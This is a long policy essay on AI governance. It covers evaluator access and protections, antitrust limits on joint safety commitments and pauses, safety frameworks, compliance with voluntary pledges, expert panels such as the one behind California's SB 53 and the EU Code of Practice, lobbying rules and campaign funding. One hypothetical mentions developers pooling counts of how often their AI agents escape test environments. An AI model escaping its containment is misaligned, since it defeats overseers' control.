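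When an employee asks whether a document is safe to share, the company should answer in writing and should not later punish anyone who followed the answer. The liaison needs this protection most, because they talk to the evaluators every day and have to make many quick judgements about what the evaluators may see.

Evaluators should be able to interview staff without a manager in the room, as METR proposed. They should not name a source to the company unless the source agrees. The company may still be able to identify a source, since some facts are known to only two or three people. Evaluators should explain that risk before the interview instead of promising complete anonymity.

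Before disciplining an employee over contact with an evaluator, a company could give written reasons and let a board committee review the case, including any confidential evidence. These steps would make a false accusation harder to sustain, though they would not protect an employee who had leaked secrets outside the agreed channels. The contract could also require the company to tell the evaluator when it removes someone who was helping with the assessment. The evaluator should then be free to report that it lost a source of information.

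Evaluators also need protection in case they suddenly lose access. If the company ends an assessment early, the contract should let the evaluator say so and publish what it has found, subject to the agreed redactions. A safe harbour should continue after the project ends, since disputes are most likely once the report is out.

Charnock and colleagues would also preserve whistleblowing rights, so that individual evaluators could report serious danger or wrongdoing to the authorities despite a confidentiality agreement. They want evaluators protected against retaliation by their own organisation as well as by the developer. An organisation that hopes for another contract might prefer its staff to keep quiet, and a junior evaluator who disagrees should be able to report the concern elsewhere.

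## Bringing rival companies to common safety commitments

An access agreement binds one company, but some safety measures work only if its competitors adopt them too. A developer that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. It might accept the delay if it knew its rivals would do the same. Companies can give each other some of that assurance by signing a voluntary commitment together, which is a public promise that no law obliges them to keep.

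Companies are poorly placed to write a common safety commitment themselves, because whichever one writes the first draft can choose thresholds that its own models already pass. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary, points out that a company that helps to set a threshold also influences when a competitor's model can go on sale. An outside institution has no model to sell, and it can privately ask each company what it would accept if the others did too, which competitors can't safely ask each other.

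Developers can do some of this work without a convener. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. By mid-September 2026 the two companies and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. A convener is most useful when a commitment would require the companies to give something up, which is also when direct talks between them are most likely to break competition law.

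### What competition law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits businesses from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output as illegal in themselves, whatever the motive. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Most technical safety work should pass that test. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks competitors are unlikely to get into serious trouble for attacking each other's models to find weaknesses, exchanging incident reports or building test models together. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans is riskier, even without a formal agreement, because it could help the companies coordinate.

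A promise between rival companies to slow down is harder to defend under antitrust law, and a safety motive may not make it legal. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites a case in which engineers argued that competing on price was unsafe. The Supreme Court called their argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the antitrust laws.

Much depends on which parties make an agreement and what they agree to do. Felstead examines four versions of the coordinated pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, other developers stop work on similar models when one developer's model is found to have a dangerous ability.

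| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with one another | High, because it looks like a restriction of output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and pauses if anyone's model fails | Uncertain; objective tests and an independent auditor would help the defence |
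| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Conveners can't make a joint restriction lawful just by having each company sign a separate contract with a respected mutual auditor, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

Private citizens can also sue over an arrangement, regardless of what officials think of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a case that four subscribers to AI services brought against the companies on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other companies' leaders publicly supported it. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic,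 OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Public statements of support are weak evidence of a bargain, but the case shows that very little contact between companies can lead to a lawsuit.

A common safety agreement could also breach European law if it limits how far companies go. Several carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. A common safety text should therefore set a minimum and state that any signatory may exceed it.

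### The argument over an exemption

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he thought they wanted protection from new competitors.

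Other officials were more encouraging about cooperation, though not about an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said genuine safety work needed no exemption because the law didn't prohibit it. Both statements appear in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which also describes a 2014 government statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks.

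That precedent helps with warnings about dangers but much less with the pace of development. The same is true of a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports the effort to attach such an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

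Companies have had little official guidance in the meantime. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and were still working on new ones when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) appeared in July. An older law on joint research offers some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to projects it covers, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to a plaintiff's actual loss, rather than triple that amount. But the law probably excludes development pauses, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the protection only partial. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special treatment.

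A convener can reduce the uncertainty by asking the companies to use the Justice Department's business review procedure, in which companies describe a planned collaboration and the department explains how it would probably respond. The procedure suits a defined project, such as a shared test for biological dangers, better than an open-ended series of meetings.

### Keeping a meeting lawful

The convener should hire its own competition lawyer, because each company's lawyer protects only that company's interests. The convener's lawyer approves a written agenda, attends the meeting and stops any discussion of prices, customers, release dates or unannounced products. Someone keeps minutes, and participants don't continue the discussion at dinner afterward.

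When the group needs sensitive facts, each company can give them to the convener separately. Suppose five developers want to know how often their agents escape test environments. The convener could circulate only the total number of escapes and the common causes. With two or three companies, even the total may reveal too much, because each can subtract its own figure.

Each company must also decide for itself whether to sign and how to comply. The convener shouldn't tell one company that another will sign only if the first does, because passing on that message, even if it's true, helps the two companies make a bargain.

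Smaller developers need a real chance to take part. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies with common commercial interests shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, but his concern is reasonable. A test that costs $5 million is a minor expense for a company worth $1 trillion but may keep a start-up out of the market. The convener can ask small companies what each clause would cost them and look for a cheaper way to achieve the same safety.

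John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, thought the companies had made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down. He told Clubic that they could have stressed joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. A convener can follow this advice by writing "complete these tests before release" instead of "wait three months". Requiring tests is also better safety policy, because waiting three months achieves nothing by itself. But careful wording won't protect an agreement whose real purpose is to hold back competition.

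### From choosing an issue to tracking the result

The convener first chooses an issue on which companies would act if their competitors did, and on which an outsider could later check what they had done. Conveners often make the mistake of choosing an issue that places no burden on any company. A likely sign of this is that the companies send public relations staff but no engineers to the first meeting. The convener also has to match the issue to the companies. Under the White House commitments of 2023, companies that mostly didn't develop models were asked to protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

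Next, the convener privately asks each company what it does now, what it would add if others did too, and what it would refuse. It should talk to the people who would carry out the commitments as well as to the lobbyists. In these talks, the convener risks passing information between rivals. If one company starts referring to another's unpublished plans, the convener should stop the discussion and call its lawyer.

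The convener uses these answers to write a neutral draft specifying who will do what, by when, and what evidence they will publish. The most common failure is wording so loose that every signatory already complies. Under one White House commitment, companies agreed to join or set up a forum for sharing information. All 16 signatories met this commitment by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks.

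The convener can test draft commitments before anyone signs by scoring every company against them. If every company already passes, the draft adds no new requirements. The convener can also ask two people who had no part in writing the draft to score the same company. If their scores differ, companies will also be able to dispute what the commitments require after signing.

**Joint negotiation** brings the companies together with academics and campaigners. Small qualifications usually weaken the text. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate" in their own policies, and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". These phrases leave the decision to the company. If negotiators insist on such a phrase, the convener can ask the company to publish its reasons whenever it decides an evaluation isn't appropriate. It is also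 a sign of trouble if campaigners stop sending comments, since some have later resigned from bodies that ignored them.

Signing a commitment publicly gives companies something to lose if they break it. But they can easily do little beyond signing, and a text with no deadline or named person responsible is a warning sign. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a mixed case. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly, set safety standards and create four layers of control: safeguards during training and deployment, internal teams to check them, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that some commentators doubted how strict and clear the controls were. Even so, outsiders can find out whether a company has hired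 an auditor and set up the committee.

Tracking whether companies keep their commitments gets the least attention because the publicity is over by then and few funders want to pay for it. If a year passes without a report on any signatory, tracking has probably failed. The convener should raise the money for tracking before the signing and give the job to someone else, because the convener has a reason to make its own agreement look successful.

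### How frontier safety frameworks spread

The idea of a frontier safety framework came from outside the large companies. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers state which dangerous abilities they could handle with existing safeguards, and when they would have to stop until the safeguards improved. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic based the policy's system of levels on the safety rules for biological laboratories. In the announcement, it credited ARC Evals with originating the approach and helping with tests for autonomous abilities.

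METR supplied the concept and some of the expertise, while Anthropic wrote its own thresholds and committed to them. Nobody had yet convened the industry. The British government partly did so when it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. OpenAI released a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Later that month, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies from several countries, including China, signed. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

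The governments turned a practice of three companies into one that sixteen had promised to adopt. Unlike an independent institute, they could offer company leaders a place at an international summit and pass laws if the companies refused. The Frontier Model Forum then published technical reports on how to put frameworks into practice.

Legislators used the same approach in 2025. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to have a safety framework and use qualified independent evaluators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents. It took effect in January 2026, according to *United States*, a summary of frontier AI rules by the lawyer Tam. Outside experts advised on both texts.

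A safety framework can be widely adopted and still not work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it. If a convener gets every company to adopt the same method, they will all adopt any mistakes in it too.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

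Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026 the company removed that promise in a new version of the policy, built around published safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

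The familiar argument against acting alone is that if a careful company stops and its competitors don't, less careful developers may produce the same dangerous models. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise should also say so, as Anthropic did.

But the new condition greatly weakens the promise. The newsletter Transformer headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). When several developers are close together, none has a significant lead, so no company would have to stop when competition made cutting corners most tempting. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. And other developers can now point out that the company best known for its pledge to pause has dropped it.

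Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, whose strongest promise closely resembled the one Anthropic removed. The Seoul text created no body to hold signatories to account. SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the change either, because it lets developers rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version with a justification. A convener could, for example, ask signatories to give 90 days' notice before weakening a commitment and to meet with the other parties during that time. The notice would give competitors a chance to offer a joint solution, though they would need legal advice before discussing a pause.

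Seven months later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. That is consistent with the February decision, since both rest on the view that one company can't do it alone.

### How well companies keep their promises

The most detailed evidence concerns the eight commitments that companies made to the White House, most of them in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scores the 16 signatories on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording was a main source of disagreement.

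The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41 per cent. Membership may have helped, but the forum's members are also large developers with more staff to write reports, and all six were among the first to sign.

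| Commitment or indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% average, partly because many companies make neither |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% average; eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% average; eleven companies scored zero |
| Sharing non-public information with government | Two of 16 companies |
| Helping citizens understand the technology | No company |

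A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish what they had done, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

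The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have tested its models before 2023 and continued. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they did for each commitment, and what they would have done anyway. A convener could easily add this requirement to the text. Companies might exaggerate, but they would have to make specific claims that employees and journalists could challenge.

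### Delaying the law or drafting it

The White House commitments give some support to the critics' worry that voluntary measures will replace law. The companies that signed in 2023 said they would follow their commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, but there was still no comprehensive federal law at the end of November 2026. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation, and the president praised the accord of September 2026 as "tremendous self-policing".

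Voluntary safety practices can lead to binding rules, because companies find it harder to call a duty impossible when they have been performing it for years. California made frontier safety frameworks a legal duty about two years after one company started the practice. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, as saying that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

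But a law based on what companies already accept may replace stronger rules. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, was reworking it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

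The record so far suggests that voluntary texts help to produce laws about disclosure more readily than laws about restraint. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its thresholds but doesn't require it to stop when a model crosses one. The EU Code is stricter, since signatories may proceed only if a model's risks are acceptable, but the signatories themselves decide whether they are. Nobody can know whether legislators would have gone further or moved sooner without the voluntary texts.

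A convener can at least make delay harder. It can ask every signatory to say publicly that it would support a law containing the same duties, and publish a list of the issues the companies refused to discuss. If a company signs the commitment and then lobbies against the same duty in a bill, the convener should say so publicly, even if it will need that company for the next agreement.

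## Taking evidence and proposals to government

A convener that wants to turn a voluntary commitment into law has to persuade officials, who also hear from the companies' lobbyists. An independent institution can send written comments, testify, join an expert panel, help with drafting or place its people inside government. Drafting and placements give it the most direct access to a rule's wording, but they usually leave the least for the public to inspect.

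### Written comments

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite comments from anyone and consider them before deciding. Agencies also ask for comments before they have proposed anything. Comments give officials facts and objections they may have missed, and a record they can defend if someone challenges the rule in court. Most comments are public, but commenters don't generally have to disclose who funds them or who paid for the research they cite.

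The November 2026 study of AI comments by Tran and colleagues covers 40 of these consultations at ten agencies. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates, mass campaigns and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. Most of the short comments came from individuals, so the results represent organisations better than individuals. The researchers used a language model to identify citations and tested it against comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for organisations that commented repeatedly.

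In submissions of equal length, civil society groups supplied 2.3 times as many citations as businesses, universities 2.4 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Since the associations represent many of the same companies, counting only what individual businesses submit may understate how much evidence industry as a whole gives agencies.

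More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so the practice is not confined to industry. An institute that has done the only research on a question has to cite itself. But if its allies cite the same paper in their comments, an official may count one finding several times. The institute can help by marking which sources are its own and including the best study with contrary findings.

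The study measures the evidence commenters supplied, but it can't show whether that evidence was accurate or influenced anyone. Tran and colleagues suggest that civil society groups act as honest brokers because they draw on many kinds of source, but a one-sided brief can also cite research, laws and news reports. On influence, they cite Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An institute that tells its funders an agency cited its comment should also tell them whether the agency changed anything.

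### Testimony

At a hearing, legislators can question an expert and hear another one disagree, usually in public. In the US House of Representatives, witnesses from outside government must disclose recent federal grants and contracts connected with the subject, related payments from foreign governments, and whether they help run an organisation with an interest in the subject. They don't have to list their institute's corporate donors, so a researcher could follow these rules without mentioning that an AI company provides a third of the institute's income. The Senate has no single disclosure rule for all its committees.

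Committee staff often choose witnesses whose views they already know, so a respected institute can add credibility to a decision the chair has already made. Witnesses also get questions far outside their work. An evaluator who has measured a model's hacking ability may have to answer, on camera, whether Congress should override state law. She can give an opinion if she labels it as one. If a confidentiality agreement covers part of what she knows, she should tell the committee beforehand which questions she can't answer, because legislators could take her silence as reassurance.

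### California's working group

Officials turn to an expert panel when they want a considered joint view, and sometimes when they want to put off a decision. Whoever appoints the panel can bias its advice by choosing its members. Federal law requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and hold mostly open meetings, but it doesn't cover a group convened by a state governor.

In September 2024, after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to advise on frontier AI. Their working group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report sets out principles under the motto "trust but verify" and takes no position on any bill. Newsom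 had called for empirical evidence, and the group also counted historical comparisons and simulations as evidence, which gave the state grounds to act before a disaster.

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, took up the group's findings in a new bill, SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* dates his amendments to the month after the final report. The California Legislature credits the group with "sound principles" in the opening findings of *SB 53*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), compares the bill with the report and lists what the bill's supporters gave up to meet objections.

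| The group's advice | What SB 53 requires | What the amendments removed |
|---|---|---|
| Make risks and safeguards public | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report with each new model | Public disclosure of risks from models used only inside the company; the state gets a confidential summary |
| Use independent evaluation | Large developers describe how they use outside assessors | Independent audits from 2030 |
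| Protect whistleblowers even when nobody has broken a law | Protection for employees who handle safety risks and report serious danger | Protection for contractors |
| Collect incident reports from developers and users | Developers report within 15 days; the public may also report | Some categories of incident that cause no harm |
| Choose thresholds that can change, and don't rely on company size | A computing threshold, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue and a yearly review | The attorney general's power to adjust who is covered |

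The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million. These cuts matter a good deal to independent evaluators. SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire them, and its new whistleblower protection doesn't cover outside testers who find something alarming. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

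SB 53 had other sources besides the report. Wiener's earlier bill had already included safety protocols and whistleblower protection, and the committee also mentions the EU AI Act as an inspiration. The working group probably did most to make a narrower bill acceptable to a governor who had rejected the first one.

Supporters and opponents both quoted the group. Anthropic wrote that the bill put "trust but verify" into practice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on company size, since a small company can also build a dangerous model. Each had a fair point, because broad principles are consistent with several bills. But a panel that has promised to take no side on legislation can't easily object when legislators drop one of its main recommendations, as they did with audits. It could agree in advance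 to publish a table like the one above after the vote, without endorsing or opposing the result.

More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft report. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of the submissions. Some objected to comparisons with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, arguing that AI companies publish much more about safety. Others wanted more examples of policies that had failed, or doubted that enough qualified evaluators existed. Bommasani and colleagues summarised these criticisms, disagreed with many of them and revised parts of the report. They kept the critics anonymous, as promised, so readers can't tell which objections came from companies with an interest in the outcome.

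### The independent chairs in Europe

The European Commission gave outside experts more power than California did. It appointed thirteen to write the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, starting in September 2024. They led four working groups, and about 1,000 participants could comment on their drafts.

In April 2025 two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused technology companies of using "structural advantages" to weaken the EU AI Code. They based this on interviews with insiders and an analysis of lobbying papers (Euronews, 2025). According to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, they found that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting, while smaller participants could often do little more than react with emojis on an online platform. Corporate Europe Observatory's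 *Coded for Privileged Access* calls this "Potemkin participation".

Others were unhappy too. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to reject the Code if it failed to protect society from systemic risks. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process after the third draft. Its director general, quoted by Eunews, said the draft had no concrete measure to protect access to reliable information. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few American companies special access as the process was ending.

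The Commission announced from the start that it would hold separate workshops for companies that provide models, because those companies would have to follow the Code. It also promised other participants transparency about those discussions, for instance through minutes. Separate meetings were defensible, since drafters need to speak to engineers to write rules that work. But participants who only read the minutes can't challenge a company's claims during the meeting. The chairs could have asked the companies to put their claims in writing and given critics a week to answer before the next draft.

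The final Code reflected pressure from both sides. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the parliamentarians who led work on the AI Act, said they had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but that model providers had "obtained important concessions". The campaigners' evidence shows more clearly who gained access than which sentences changed as a result.

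Some things that affected the chairs' independence were outside their control. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports a complaint to the European Ombudsman that consultancies the Commission had hired to help with the drafting had conflicts of interest. In February 2026, the Ombudswoman opened a separate inquiry into whether the Code exempts companies from some of the AI Act's duties on energy information (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026). Before accepting such a role, an expert should ask who will run the secretariat, who else is advising it and what interests they have declared.

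Four of the thirteen European experts also wrote or reviewed the California report. They include Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead writers, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who reviewed the draft. The overlap is understandable in a small field, and it saves each government from starting afresh. But officials elsewhere may mistake agreement between the two texts for independent confirmation.

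### Drafting and placing staff: RAND and Horizon

Officials who ask an institute for help with drafting get language from people who know what is technically possible. The institute gets a chance to set definitions and thresholds that few legislators will read closely, and it can misuse that chance by writing its own preferences into them.

A California legislative committee's analysis of SB 53 lists the three non-profits that sponsored the bill (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) and the organisations that supported or opposed it. An institute that advises the White House on an executive order may leave no comparable public record.

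The best-known AI example is the work of RAND, a large American research institute, on President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of safety tests. Politico reported that December that RAND had helped to draft it. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for work on AI and biosecurity. Critics argued that a funder with strong views about catastrophic risk was gaining influence over federal policy through a respected intermediary. RAND confirmed that its staff had advised on the order and defended this as a normal part of its work for policymakers.

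That October, Politico had also reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which used Open Philanthropy money to place fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics worried that the fellows would draw attention away from existing harms and towards licensing rules that could favour leading AI companies. Horizon said that the fellows worked for the offices that hosted them, and that neither it nor its funder directed their work.

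The reporting showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that a fellow had changed a particular bill or that RAND's advice was wrong. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so nobody can learn much about its long-term effects. But the criticism had a sound basis, because the public couldn't have known from reading a bill that an outside funder was paying someone who worked on it.

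AI companies have used a similar route. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others had helped fund AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. An institute that objects to this should hold its own fellowships to the same standard.

Fellows give officials expertise they often can't afford to hire. Ethics rules in Congress and the agencies limit what outside-funded staff can do, but they don't guarantee that the public can easily find out who pays these staff. The sponsoring institute can publish each fellow's name, host office, dates and source of funds. The host office should choose the fellow and keep them away from decisions that directly affect the sponsor or its main donors. The fellow should also know that they won't lose the stipend or the next job for criticising the sponsor's favourite policy.

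### How much a charity may lobby

American charities can lobby, though many avoid it because they misunderstand the rules. By default, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a standard that is hard to apply. Most public charities can instead choose the expenditure test, which sets a dollar limit based on what the charity spends on its charitable purposes each year.

For an institute that spends $4 million a year, the calculation works like this:

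| Part of annual spending | Share it may use for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $2.5 million | 5% | $125,000 |
| **Total** | | **$350,000** |

The institute can spend up to a quarter of that total, $87,500, on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. If it spends $400,000 on lobbying in total, it owes $12,500, a 25 per cent tax on the extra $50,000. It risks losing its tax exemption if it goes more than 50 per cent over its limits across a four-year period. Under this test, no charity can spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying, a ceiling it reaches when its annual spending is $17 million.

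Much of what a policy institute does falls outside the lobbying limit. Lobbying here means supporting or opposing legislation, so comments on an agency's proposed rule don't count. Neither does nonpartisan research that presents the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own conclusions, even if it favours one side. Technical advice or testimony given at a committee's written request is also excluded. The request must come from the committee, not just one member, so the institute should ask for the letter before it starts work.

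Staff time is usually the largest lobbying cost. If an analyst who costs $200,000 a year spends a quarter of her time urging legislators to pass a bill, the institute has used $50,000 of its allowance. It therefore needs timesheets that separate research from lobbying. Some organisations must also register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which has its own definition of lobbying and covers certain contacts with executive officials as well as with Congress.

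A charity in England and Wales may campaign to change the law if that supports its charitable purpose. There is no percentage limit on this political activity, but it can't become the charity's only continuing activity, and the charity can't support a political party. Charities that spend above set amounts on campaigning before an election may also have to register with the Electoral Commission.

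### Disclosing affiliations in a policy paper

A policy paper can meet every lobbying rule and still mislead the officials who read it. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024, for example, omitted five authors' company ties. Casper and colleagues also criticized its substance. They thought its proposed milestones were too vague to tell when policymakers had reached them, and pointed out that an existing database of AI risks arguably already met the first one. The authors could have answered that criticism on its merits, but the missing affiliations gave readers a reason to doubt their motives.

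The companies included World Labs, Databricks and Together AI, and new AI rules might affect all three. The authors' later note didn't name the companies either, so to identify them, a legislator's aide would have had to look up seventeen people one at a time.

Three of the five authors also contributed to the California report. Fei-Fei Li co-led it, Percy Liang was a senior adviser and Ion Stoica reviewed the draft. The report's opening pages list all three by university. It called for more disclosure, independent evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, so its recommendations don't look like favours to industry. But readers should know the authors' company roles when they judge that for themselves.

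A useful disclosure names the company and explains the connection, for example, "The second author co-founded [company name], which trains AI models, and owns shares in it. The law proposed here would apply to that company." The disclosure belongs on the first page and in the summary, because officials may read nothing else. It should cover paid advice, recent jobs, large donors and any company that saw the draft. If a confidentiality agreement keeps an author from including relevant facts in the paper, the disclosure should mention the agreement.

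### Campaign money

American charities can't support or oppose candidates for office, but their donors and the companies they work with can. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. This type of non-profit may lobby far more than a charity and doesn't have to name its donors. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, the gift was made on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections.

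The group also passed at least $5.5 million from other, unnamed donors to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but when money comes through such a group, voters see only the group's name. Anthropic's condition keeps its own money out of election advertisements. But if Anthropic pays for the group's polling and events, the group can send more of its other donations to super PACs.

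On the other side, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have supported Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), a statement from June, describes their support as personal. The company wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates and that no outside political group spoke for it. A voter may still reasonably doubt that the president's support is so separate from the company's politics. Transformer credits Leading the Future with disclosing all its donors, which Public First Action doesn't do.

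A senator who has faced hostile advertisements from a network that Anthropic helps to fund may not distinguish between that network and an evaluator that works with Anthropic, even if the two are unconnected. The link can look closer because some of the network's named donors come from the AI safety community, where evaluators find many of their staff. One of these donors is Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic.

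An institute that wants both parties to listen should refuse money from campaign groups and avoid sharing staff with them. Its leaders should also stay out of AI-related election campaigns, which includes not donating their own money. That's a sacrifice for people who think an election could decide how safely companies build AI, and some of them would do better to work for an openly political group.

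OpenAI also wrote in its June statement that groups should be honest about whom they represent. It had pursued that question more aggressively in 2025. While defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its corporate restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, the group behind SB 53's sponsor Encode Justice, and the Midas Project, which had registered support for the bill.

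Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, a state safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court against OpenAI and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode said that Musk had not funded it. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in whether Musk was paying for outside support in the case. Its demand for messages about SB 53 is much harder to connect to that question, and it could discourage other small groups from speaking to legislators.

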